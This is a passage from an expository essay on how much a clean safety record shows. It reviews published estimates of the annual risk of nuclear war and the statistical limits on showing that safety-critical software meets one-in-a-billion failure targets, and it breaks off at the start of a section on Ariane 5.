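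The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 is reassuring if we measure the danger by the number of warheads, because the Cold War then looks like a severe test that the world passed. It is less reassuring if we count pairs of potential nuclear enemies, since that makes the early decades look easy. Both measures are reasonable, because more warheads mean more things that can go wrong, and more nuclear-armed states mean more quarrels that could turn nuclear. We can't tell from the record which matters more.

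None of these curves allows for crises. Martin Hellman, an engineer best known for his work on cryptography, suggests in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably held more than 10% of all the risk in the 66 years he studied. If so, the whole period held less risk than ten months like October 1962. Decades without nuclear war therefore amount to less than a year's experience at that level of danger, and a single year of similar crises could carry as much risk as the whole period.

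The risk of accidental nuclear war also depends on the pressure to launch on warning, which a count of warheads doesn't capture. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) estimates the chance that a mishap would have started a nuclear war during the 44 years of the Cold War at 18% with no such pressure at any point, and 71% with that pressure throughout.

### Estimates from chains of events

Most published estimates of the risk of nuclear war use the precursor arithmetic applied earlier to close calls at National Airport. The analyst breaks the path to war into steps, then estimates how likely each step is, using history for steps that have happened and judgement for those that haven't.

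Hellman's 2008 model covers a war between Russia and the United States that grows out of something like the Cuban missile crisis. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, set out its four numbers:

- Events that could start such a crisis occur 0.06 times a year.
- One in three of them becomes a crisis.
- A crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon with a probability between 10% and 50%.
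- That first use leads to full-scale war with a probability between 10% and 50%.

Multiplying them gives between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. The range comes entirely from the last two steps, for which there is no history. Baum and colleagues argue that the first two numbers should have been ranges too, because they rest on only three possible starting events, and slightly different luck could have produced one or five. Hellman's later chapter puts the bottom of the range for first use at 1% instead of 10%, which would lower the bottom of the final estimate to 0.002% a year.

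In that chapter Hellman uses a simpler method. He argues that 10% a year is too high, since the world has survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence. He also argues that 0.1% is too low, because it would mean the world could go about a thousand years before war became likely. With one major crisis every 66 years, the world would have to get through about fifteen crises like the one over Cuba, which he finds hard to believe. He settles on the value in between, about 1% a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%.

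Hellman's lower bound depends on how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis was. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war between one in three and even. One such crisis every 66 years would mean a risk of about 0.5% to 0.8% a year. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk at 1 in 100. If Bundy was right, crises of this kind add only 0.015% a year, far below Hellman's lower bound, and the world would have an 86% chance of surviving fifteen of them. Other routes to war could make up the difference, but Hellman would need separate evidence for those.

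Lundgren averages the midpoint of Kennedy's range with Bundy's figure and gets a 21% chance of war in the Cuban crisis. He then lowers that estimate because war did not follow. He assumes that all the other Cold War crises together were about as dangerous as a second Cuban crisis. After adjusting for their peaceful endings as well, he estimates a 14% chance of war for all the crises combined.

His second pathway is a mishap that someone mistakes for an attack. He starts from a list of twenty mishaps, mostly American, and doubles it, assuming the Soviet side had as many. He adds false missile warnings, which he weights five times as heavily as ordinary mishaps during a crisis because leaders would have fifteen minutes or less to find the mistake. He counts one case in which a command system mistook a mishap for an attack. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming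 American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the warning bunker, told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence and his instructions required him to report it as real.

Lundgren puts the chance of accidental nuclear war during the Cold War at 35%, or 15% without the Petrov incident. More than half of the estimate therefore depends on whether the report by Petrov, a Soviet officer, counts as a failure of the Soviet system or as the system working. Both readings are defensible, since Petrov was part of the system but broke its rules.

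The third pathway is a conventional war among the great powers that turns nuclear. Before 1945, great powers went to war with each other at a rate of roughly 2.5% a year. Lundgren assumes that nuclear weapons deter some of these wars, that 65% of those not deterred would turn nuclear, and that the strength of deterrence can be judged only from the peace among them since 1945. These assumptions yield a 19% chance of nuclear war. He concedes that he gives deterrence all the credit for the peace, though other things may have helped.

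Lundgren estimates that the three pathways together gave a 61% chance of nuclear war during the Cold War, or 2.1% a year. This estimate allows for the possibility of more crises and false alarms than there were. When he counts only the crises and mishaps that did occur, he gets 44%, or 1.3% a year. He also tests the 61% estimate by halving or doubling each input. It falls to 16% if every change lowers the risk and rises to 95% if every change raises it.

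Even Lundgren's 61% estimate of the chance of a nuclear war during the Cold War leaves a 39% chance of avoiding one, so the absence of a war is not very surprising on his figures. His estimates already account for the fact that no war happened, so that fact is no reason to lower them again.

Baum and colleagues have the most detailed model but give no numerical estimate. They describe fourteen scenarios in which a state either strikes first on purpose because it feels threatened or fires at an enemy it wrongly believes has already attacked. The total rate of nuclear war is the frequency of serious threats times the chance that one leads to a first strike, plus the frequency of false beliefs in an attack times the chance that one leads to a launch. They also list sixty historical incidents that might have become nuclear wars, but decline to rate how close each one came because historians disagree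 and any estimate would require "considerable guesswork".

The model by Baum and his colleagues is still useful for finding omissions. Lundgren leaves out surprise attacks in peacetime, unauthorised launches and nuclear terrorism, while Baum and his colleagues include a terrorist bomb that leaders mistake for the start of an enemy attack. They also argue against counting Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one nuclear war in 72 years and using 1 in 72 as the annual risk, because in 1945 only one country had the bomb and no other could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

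### Forecasters, and the case against a number

Another approach is to ask people with good forecasting records. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a survey of nuclear experts and experienced forecasters. The median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045, and the median forecaster gave 1%. That is about 0.25% and 0.05% a year. The published estimates line up like this:

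| Estimate | What it covers | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | War from a crisis like Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Hellman, later chapter | Major nuclear war | about 1% |
| Lundgren, actual crises and mishaps | Nuclear war, Cold War years only | 1.3% |
| Lundgren, three pathways | Nuclear war, Cold War years only | 2.1% |
| 2024 panel, experts | More than ten million deaths | 0.25% |
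| 2024 panel, forecasters | More than ten million deaths | 0.05% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events and periods. A single bomb on a battlefield would end the 81-year record but would not kill ten million people. The panels were also looking ahead from 2024, while Lundgren was looking back at the Cold War. Even so, the forecasters' estimate and Hellman's in the later chapter differ by a factor of about twenty, and the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 would be only a little more than twice as likely if the forecasters were right as if Hellman were.

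Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* argues that analysts should not give a number at all. It was written in October 2022, when commentators were putting the risk of Russian nuclear use as high as 25%. Nuclear war is too rare for past frequency to help, a point the economist Alain Enthoven made by telling an Air Force general that the two of them had fought the same number of nuclear wars. In the commentary's view, Bayesian methods only help people adjust their own opinions, and there is no way to decide between Kennedy's estimate of one in three and Bundy's of one in a hundred. Teams of skilled forecasters don't solve the problem because they depend on a good base rate, which nobody has.

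The commentary adds that Russian leaders gain by making threats in public, while much of the effort to calm a crisis happens in private. Observers who raise their estimates of the risk after every threat but never see the private reassurances will have no reason to lower them. It recommends describing the paths that could lead to nuclear use and making each one less attractive, or at most saying that the risk is "more than yesterday".

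This is a good argument against a precise figure like the 16.8% one commentator had offered, but it is weaker against rough estimates. The claim that nobody can decide between competing guesses is too strong. Eighty-one years without nuclear war count heavily against a risk of 10% a year, though they don't do much to separate 1% from 0.1%. People who choose which path to block first also have to judge which is more likely, and a government that pays for a safer warning system is in effect assuming that the risk of false alarms is above some minimum, even if it never writes the number down.

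Short-term forecasts have the same problem. In March 2022 Robert de Neufville, one of the three people behind the fourteen-scenario model and a forecaster with a strong record, put the chance of at least one death from nuclear use by 1 July at 4%. No such death occurred. The probability of that outcome was 96% if he was right and 99.6% if the true chance was a tenth of his figure, so we can learn almost nothing from it about his judgement.

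### Were the near misses near?

Baum and colleagues cite two opposing views of how close past incidents came to nuclear war. Lewis and others argued in 2014 that many came quite close, while Tertrais argued in 2017 that none since the Second World War had.

One argument for Tertrais's side is that if dozens of incidents had each come close to causing a war, at least one should have done so. Since none did, they can't have been very close. Alan Phillips, who compiled the list of twenty mishaps that Lundgren used, guessed that each carried a 1% to 10% chance of war. If there were forty such incidents, the chance of avoiding war in all of them was only 1.5% at 10% each, but 67% at 1% each. So the argument works against the 10% figure, provided the incidents were roughly alike.

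The forty crises were not alike. If 39 were harmless and the Cuban crisis had a 1 in 3 chance of ending in war, the world had a 67% chance of getting through all forty. That is the same as if each had carried a 1% chance of war, so a low average risk is compatible with one very dangerous crisis. The Cuban crisis's peaceful ending is only about one and a half times as likely on Bundy's estimate as on Kennedy's one in three, so it does little to settle which of them was right.

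The statistical argument also leaves out how often near misses happen. Suppose an analyst in 2026 doesn't know how likely a year is to contain a near miss or how likely a near miss is to become a war, and applies Laplace's rule to both. If she finds no near misses in 81 years, she puts the chance of war at 0.6% a year. If she finds ten years that contained one, her estimate of the chance that a near miss becomes a war drops from 50% to 8%, but near misses now look much more common, and her overall estimate is 1.1%. With forty such years it is 1.2%. Discovering more near misses makes each one look less likely to lead to war and hardly changes the total. The number of encounters at National Airport cancelled out for the same reason. To learn more, she needs evidence of how close a particular incident came to war that doesn't depend on the fact that none followed.

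Scott Sagan, a political scientist, looked for such evidence in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and false alarms in the US nuclear forces. Benoît Pelopidas argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that scholars and officials overestimate how well leaders controlled nuclear crises. Both think luck played a larger part than is acknowledged in the official histories, and that secrecy and self-protection keep many relevant facts out of the files.

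On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane lost its way over the Arctic and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters went up to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles went to protect it. Sagan points out that the only remaining control on those missiles was the discipline of the individual pilots. The two groups of fighters never met. On the same day, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it had a nuclear torpedo. A member of its crew later said that the captain had ordered the torpedo armed and that others had talked him out of it. Several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to invade Cuba, but the Americans didn't know that Soviet troops there had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, a fact that came out thirty years later.

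So Bundy and Kennedy both made their estimates without facts that would have alarmed them. But missing facts are not always alarming. Some later accounts of the submarine say that the captain was never close to firing, and Baum and colleagues use the episode to show how ambiguous this history is. If the archives hold many more incidents that ended quietly, that would lower the average danger of an incident, which would support Tertrais. The records could support Sagan only if they showed the decisions made inside each incident and who could have made them differently.

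Calling an outcome lucky also requires some idea of what would usually have happened. Petrov distrusted the alarm partly because he thought the United States would not attack with only five missiles. On the submarine, other officers calmed the captain. When Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba, Kennedy dropped his earlier plan to attack the missile site responsible. These may have been individual acts of good sense that someone else in the same position would not have repeated, or it may be that most people who hold such weapons look hard for reasons not to use them.

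The two explanations make different predictions. If someone in that position holds back half the time, the probability that five out of five would do so is 3%. If they hold back 95% of the time, it is 77%. Five real decisions to hold back would therefore favour dependable restraint by about 25 to 1. But five are hard to find, because the fighter pilots over the Arctic never had to decide, and it is unclear how close the submarine's captain came to that point. Even five refusals in the twentieth century would not settle how a different leader would behave with a different warning system.

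### Can survivors count their own survival?

One objection is that all this evidence comes from survivors. A large enough nuclear war would have left nobody to compile a list of near misses. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) develops this idea mainly for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions, but the reasoning also applies to nuclear war.

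Suppose a disaster has a probability P of happening in some past period, and observers have a probability Q of existing afterwards if it does. Among the cases in which observers exist, the share with a disaster in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose a disaster has a 50% chance of happening, and observers have a 10% chance of surviving it if it does. Only 9% of the cases that still have observers afterward would include a disaster, so observers who estimated the risk from their own history would put it at 9% instead of 50%. If no one could survive the disaster, observers would always find a clean record, however likely the disaster had been, and the record would be no evidence of safety. This limit on what survivors can observe is called the anthropic shadow. Baum and colleagues cite it as a reason to think that the risk of nuclear war is higher than its historical frequency suggests.

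The anthropic shadow is small for nuclear weapons, because most ways of breaking the record would have left plenty of people to notice. Billions would have survived a nuclear torpedo fired at a destroyer or a few bombs in South Asia. The shadow can hide only the very largest wars, and even those only in part. Lundgren supposes in one calculation that a nuclear war followed by famine would kill 80% of humanity. If we treat that as a 20% chance that any given observer would still be here, the likelihood ratio favouring an annual risk of 0.1% over one of 10% falls from about 4,700 to about 1,000, and the ratio favouring 0.1% over 1% falls from 2.1 to 1.2.

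Even this adjustment may be a mistake. The philosopher John Leslie described a prisoner who faces a large firing squad and finds that every shot has missed. Although the prisoner would not be alive to wonder about it if they had hit him, his survival is still evidence about whether the squad meant to kill him.

Someone born before 1945 can give the same reply. Suppose she thought a safe world and a dangerous one equally likely, and wrote down in advance what she would believe if she reached 2026 without a nuclear war. She should have planned to favour the safe world, because she was more likely to reach 2026 in it. Nothing she learns on arrival gives her a reason to change that plan. In her 2023 essay *SSA Rejects Anthropic Shadow, Too*, Jessica Taylor similarly argues that the shadow fails under both main rules philosophers use for reasoning from one's own existence.

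The disagreement is partly about what the prior already takes into account. Two facts bear on the hazard: people are still alive, and there has been no nuclear war. If any nuclear war would have killed everyone, the second fact adds nothing to the first. But survival is itself evidence of a low hazard, so an observer should update on it unless her prior already includes it. Jewell similarly warned engineers not to count survival twice when a plant has already reached a certain age.

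The anthropic shadow is a stronger concern for ancient asteroid impacts than for nuclear war. People who worried about nuclear war in 1945 could form a prior estimate of the risk, but no human existed to do so before the asteroid impacts. In a universe with many planets, observers might appear on the ones that escaped disaster, however high the risk. Whether their existence is evidence about the risk is disputed.

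### How long a peace must last to show a change

Many historians believe that relations between states improved after 1945, partly because of nuclear weapons. The quiet since then is often called the long peace. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, tested the idea in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), using 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003.

He defined large wars as the deadliest quarter of wars. There were 19 of them up to 1939, about one every six years, and five from 1940 to 2003, about one every thirteen. The lower rate after 1939 could be due to chance, because wars start at irregular intervals. If large wars had started at random at the average rate for the whole period, about one in seven 64-year stretches would have had five or fewer.

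Clauset built more realistic models in which the rate and severity of war never changed, and used them to simulate many alternative histories. Patterns like the long peace turned up fairly often. He calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before the data alone could show that something had changed. The rate of war could still have fallen by an amount too small to detect yet.

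His data include wars between countries of every size. For wars among the great powers, Lundgren uses a list by the political scientist Jack Levy, who counted nine general wars between 1495 and 1945. They began in about 2.6% of the years when no such war was already under way. At that rate, the probability of 81 years without one would be 12%. It would fall to 5% if none began before about 2059. If the true rate had halved in 1945, it would take more than 220 years without a general war to make the halving twenty times as likely as no change.

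The same arithmetic applies to the end of New START. If its expiry either left the annual chance of nuclear use at 1% or raised it to 2%, it would take nearly 300 more years without nuclear use to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. Nuclear use in the first year wouldn't settle the question either, because it would be only twice as likely at 2% as at 1%.

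## Software that has never failed and the one-in-a-billion requirement

A clean record is about as informative as it can be when it belongs to a computer program that nobody changes and that does the same job in the same conditions. Software doesn't rust or crack, so its hazard shouldn't rise with age. Every copy is identical, so an analyst can add up the running time of all of them, as with the years of the ten identical dams. She doesn't have to correct for growing traffic or for managers trimming safety margins. Even so, for the most critical software, a clean record can be thousands of times too short to show that the software meets the one-in-a-billion requirement.

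### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation authorities want catastrophic failure conditions in an airliner to occur less than once in a billion hours of operation, or 10^(−9) per hour. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this target is less strict than it looks. If one critical system on each of 1,000 aircraft just met the target, the fleet would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

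Littlewood and Strigini asked whether anyone could show, before a program went into service, that it met such a target. They concluded that nobody could, mainly because software fails for different reasons than a pump or a bearing does.

Mechanical parts wear out, and engineers know from experience roughly how long they last. They can make a part stronger than it needs to be, or fit a spare. A program fails because of a design fault, a mistake that has been there since someone wrote it. It fails whenever it meets the exact circumstances that trigger the fault, and works correctly otherwise. Its failures look random only because nobody knows when those circumstances will occur. A spare copy of the program doesn't help, because it contains the same mistake. Extra strength has no clear equivalent in software, because a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but a program that handles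 the inputs 9 and 11 correctly may still fail on 10.

At the time, the one-in-a-billion figure formally excluded software faults. The aviation standard set no failure rate for software because its drafters did not trust any method of estimating one, and it recommended good development practices instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that if the figure came from an analysis of the risk to the aircraft, it had to cover every cause of failure, including design mistakes.

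### An even chance of lasting as long again

Consider an observer who has no prior belief about a program and treats every failure rate as equally likely. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, Littlewood and Strigini show that its chance of running for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

This is the same formula as for the chemical plant with a constant hazard, and it gives the program an even chance of running for as long again without failing. Reaching a median time to failure of a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of testing, which would take 114 years with a thousand copies running side by side.

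A shorter test does little to rule out bad software. A program that fails 10,000 times as often as the target allows still has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 hours of testing without a failure. A clean result therefore favours software that meets the target over this program by only 1.1 to 1.

An observer with strong prior beliefs can reach the required confidence sooner, but most of that confidence then comes from the beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that must have a median time to failure of a million hours and has passed a thousand-hour test. An observer with no prior belief would give it about a 0.1% chance of lasting a million hours. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what someone would have to believe before the test to put that chance at 50% after it. In one example, the observer already put it at 45.8%, so the test added about four percentage points. In another,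 the observer started at 49.9%, and the test added about a tenth of a point.

### Diminishing returns from debugging

Real programs do fail during testing, and programmers repair the faults they find. Reliability growth models use the times between successive failures to estimate how reliable the program has become. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to a command and control system and estimated the mean time to the next failure at several stages. The table gives both times in the same units.

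| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

By the 40th failure, the testers had run the program for about 22 times its estimated mean time to failure at that point. By the 130th, they had run it for about 70 times the updated estimate. If the trend continued, making the program a hundred times more reliable would take very roughly 6,000 times as much running time.

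The improvement slows because testers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program with a hundred such faults would fail about once in fifty years, and repairing any one of them would barely change that.

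A repair can also introduce a new fault, which might be worse than the old one. The repaired program has to run for a long time without a failure before anyone can be confident that it has no new fault, which again raises the question of how much a clean record can show.

Butler and Finelli, two engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a program that just met this target fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

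Butler and Finelli also looked at six programs from an earlier debugging experiment. In one of them, removing six bugs cut the chance of failure on each input from 98% to 0.08%. If the program kept improving at that pace, it would reach the target after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

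Testing can be practical when a program rarely receives inputs. If it receives only one a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, about sixteen months of testing would be enough. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed would take at least as long as actual use. This exception is more relevant to a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong. For such systems, engineers usually measure the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails when the plant needs it.

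### Process, redundancy and proof

Since testing couldn't supply enough confidence, Littlewood and Strigini considered what else might.

A company's past success is one possible source of evidence that its next program will meet the requirement. If its methods have produced ten successful programs out of ten, Laplace's rule still gives an 8% chance that the next one will fall short, which is high when the consequence might be a crash. The calculation also assumes that the next program is similar to the earlier ones and that someone knows those ten met the target, which would have required an enormous record for each. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether writing software to land an aircraft is similar to writing software to control it in flight, and found no accepted way to measure such similarity.

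Separate teams can write versions of the same program and let a computer take a majority vote, but how much this redundancy helps depends on whether the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli give an example with three versions, each failing once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the whole system would then fail about once in 90 million hours. If the failures aren't independent, the chance of a system failure in a single hour could be as high as about 1%.

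There is good evidence that separately written versions of a program don't fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so separate teams tend to make mistakes in the same places. A later analysis of the same data found that voting still helps, with a vote among three versions five to nine times as reliable as a single version. That is far less than in Butler and Finelli's example, where independence would make the vote about 330,000 times as reliable.

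Testing a particular set of versions for independence has the same problem as testing the program. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two of them would fail together a few times in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the testers might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

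Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically, without statistics, that a program does what its specification requires. But people and proof-checking tools make mistakes, and a flawed proof gives no indication of how bad the program might be. Even a correct proof applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such problem.

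Combining all this evidence would help, but the result was still expected to fall far short of what some systems required. The alternative was to design the surrounding system so that the software didn't need to be so reliable. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, analysts were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection also had to have a separate safety system.

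### The argument twenty years later

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short review of their own earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) said that paper's basic message still held. Assessors could make only limited claims about a system before it had operated, and some requirements exceeded those limits. Requirements had even become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had needed a probability of failure on demand of one in ten million, while a newer reactor design proposed for Britain needed one in a billion.

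Testing had improved because faster and cheaper computers could simulate far more demands, but this moved some of the doubt to the test equipment. A billion simulated demands are of little use if the simulator never produces the dangerous ones, or if the program that checks the answers fails to catch wrong answers. Proof tools had also improved and more people used them, but, disappointingly, nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

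Many writers, including some who agreed with Littlewood and Strigini, misread them as setting a fixed limit on the reliability anyone could demonstrate, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had set no such number. The limit depends on the system, the evidence people can collect about it and how much testing they can do. A nuclear protection system might consist of a few lines of code, whereas air traffic control depends on huge networks of interacting programs, so it would be absurd to apply the same limit to both.

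Some readers had used the 1993 argument to defend the aviation standard, reasoning that if nobody could demonstrate that software met the one-in-a-billion requirement, the standard was right not to require a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed. An honest calculation might show little reason for confidence in a flight-control system before it flew, and they thought the public should know that.

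### Software that may have no faults at all

The main reply to the 1993 argument starts with the possibility that a program has no faults and so will never fail, which the argument's "no prior belief" calculation leaves out. An observer who treats every failure rate as equally likely gives this possibility zero probability, because a failure rate of zero is only one point in a continuous range. Her confidence that the program will keep running without failure therefore always falls towards zero as the period she considers gets longer.

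Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 review moves toward estimating the probability that a program is fault-free. When programmers follow good practice or prove a program correct, they are trying to remove every fault. Success is evidence that no faults remain, but it gives little information about how often a faulty program would fail, such as once in a thousand hours or once in a million. An assessor can therefore more naturally turn this evidence into a probability that there are no faults than into a failure rate.

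Suppose an assessor puts that probability at 50% and admits that she has no idea how often the program would fail if it did have faults. For any given failure rate, she can calculate the program's chance of surviving a further period. She can then use the rate that makes that chance lowest. Strigini and Povyakalo analysed this case in 2013, and it gives the following results:

| Further running time | Chance of no failure, with no prior belief | Lowest chance, if 50% likely to be fault-free |
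|---|---|---|
| As long as the clean record | 50% | 83% |
| Ten times as long | 9% | 60% |
| A hundred times as long | 1% | 52% |
| For ever | 0% | 50% |

The difference is greatest for the distant future, which matters for a fleet that will fly for decades. But someone has to justify the 50%. It might be reasonable for a shutdown system of a few lines that programmers have proved correct, but it would not be for air traffic control software.

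The benefit also disappears with the first failure, which proves that the program has a fault. If the assessor has no other beliefs about the program, the lowest possible chance that it handles one more demand without failing drops to zero. To avoid that, she needs separate evidence that the program would be reliable even if it had a fault.

### Reasoning from the least favourable prior

The last column of that table uses conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011. The assessor states only the few prior beliefs she can justify, then takes the most pessimistic conclusion that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give after the test.

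In an example from Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a safety system must fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Its developers aimed for 1 in 100,000, and before testing, the assessor is 75% confident that they achieved it. She has no other beliefs about the failure probability.

The least favourable prior puts the 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000, where good software is most likely to fail a test. It puts the other 25% just above 1 in 10,000, where unacceptable software is most likely to pass. That leaves two hypotheses, as with the dam. Software with the lower failure rate has a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests, and software with the higher rate has a 37% chance. If the software passes them all, her confidence that it meets the requirement rises from 75% to 88%. Her confidence reaches 99% after about 39,000 tests without a failure.

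The calculation shows that anyone who accepts the initial 75% and agrees that the tests are independent should end up at least this confident, so she doesn't have to believe in this odd two-point prior.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that this kind of caution can require much more testing. Salako and Muhammad begin with an older calculation that treats every probability of failure between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under that uniform prior, software must handle 4,602 demands without a failure before it has a 99% chance of handling the next 46. They then keep only how much probability the prior places below one in a million, between one in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Under the least favourable prior that fits those three amounts, the software must handle 46,861 demands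 without a failure, about ten times as many, because the assessor no longer claims to know the exact shape of her prior.

One failure roughly doubles the total under the uniform prior, to 9,229 demands, but raises the conservative total only to 52,320, because the conservative calculation had already allowed for much worse software. Under some other prior beliefs, no number of successes after a failure is enough.

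The comparison between the totals is more informative than the totals. The uniform prior gives a 99.99% probability that the software fails on more than 1 in 10,000 demands, which is a pessimistic starting point for a safety system that specialists have built with care.

### Tests that all pass together

The calculations so far assume that the tests are independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examine what happens if the tests are correlated, so that one success makes the next more likely.

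In the extreme case, either every test passes or every test fails. Software with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of passing every test, whether it faced ten or ten billion. A perfect program would also pass them all, so the likelihood ratio between the two stays at 1.0001 however long the testing goes on. Similarly, Russell's chicken could not use its first hundred days of meals to distinguish between two farmers who would both feed it for that long.

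Faulty software can pass every test because the simulator produces only easy demands or because the checking program fails to recognise a wrong answer. More tests with the same equipment will repeat the same mistake.

Suppose the assessor who began with 75% confidence gives a 1% probability to the software being just over the limit, with tests that all pass or fail together. The table shows how this small doubt affects her lowest justifiable confidence that the software meets the requirement. In the last column, she starts out 75% confident that the software has no faults at all, rather than that it fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands.

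| Successful tests | No doubt about independence | 1% doubt | 1% doubt, good software is fault-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 87% | 88% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 200,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 98.7% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 34% | 98.7% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% | 98.7% |

With the 1% doubt, confidence rises, levels off and then collapses as the clean run gets longer. Software that fails once in 100,000 demands would almost certainly have failed somewhere in a million independent tests, so a longer clean run makes it more likely that the software is the kind whose tests all pass together. The collapse doesn't happen if the good software may be fault-free, because fault-free software would also pass every test.

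If she can't rule out that the remaining 25% is all software of the correlated kind, her confidence stays at 75% however many successes she sees, even in the fault-free case.

The 0.3% figure is a lower limit and a poor estimate. After a million clean tests, most people would suspect that the software was much better than 1 in 100,000, and the least favourable prior gives no weight to that. But the doubt is reasonable, and the assessor can't remove it by running more of the same tests. She could check the equipment instead, for example by feeding the checking program wrong answers to see whether it catches them.

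Occasional failures among a large number of successes can help an assessor gain confidence in the software, because they show that the tests don't all pass or fail together. Salako and Zhao found that confidence can then climb towards certainty as further successes accumulate, provided the assessor didn't start out too suspicious that the results were correlated. This may take a great many successes, because each failure also counts against the software.

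### Four years without a leap day

Some engineers reject this whole approach. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that a program's chance of failure usually isn't the same each time it runs, even if nobody changes it. (Tudor's company sells tools for proving software correct, which is the alternative they recommend.)

One example is a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have worked perfectly for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day. Another program counts its own runs and can't count past 65,535, so it would work every time until the 65,536th run and then fail.

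The leap-year program shows how easily an analyst can choose the wrong measure of exposure. The exposure that matters for this fault is the number of leap days, and the record contained none. Running more identical copies helps only if they meet different conditions. Running 10,000 copies through the same four years would produce 350 million hours of clean operation and still no leap days.

Supporters of statistical testing would answer that testers should reproduce the real mix of conditions, including unusual dates. Daniels and Tudor reply that it is very hard to identify everything a program depends on. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing for its most critical software, but the current aviation standard, DO-178C, does not rely on estimated failure rates.

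Daniels and Tudor themselves appeal to a clean record. They write that in nearly thirty years no airliner had been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard failed to meet its requirements. This is much better evidence than any test before service could provide. If aircraft with such software flew a billion hours in that time, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 such accidents per billion hours for all the software on board combined. The record is also consistent with Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 claim that only a very large amount of use would show whether a program was this reliable.

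The record is clean only because it leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, as its designers had specified. When an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, its software had delayed the braking systems, as required, until both main wheels were carrying weight. Daniels and Tudor themselves cite these accidents and conclude that engineers should concentrate on writing better requirements.

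## Carrying a record over to a changed system: Ariane 5, Therac-25 and driverless cars

Airliner software built up its clean record in particular aircraft doing particular jobs. Engineers often want to carry such a record over to a new machine or a new version of the program, because starting again from zero is expensive. Whether they can depends partly on the operational profile, which is the mix of demands and conditions a system meets in use. A record is evidence only about the profile it comes from, and the profile can change even if the code doesn't.

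### Ariane 5: old code on a faster rocket

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the launch sequence began, it swerved, broke up and exploded.

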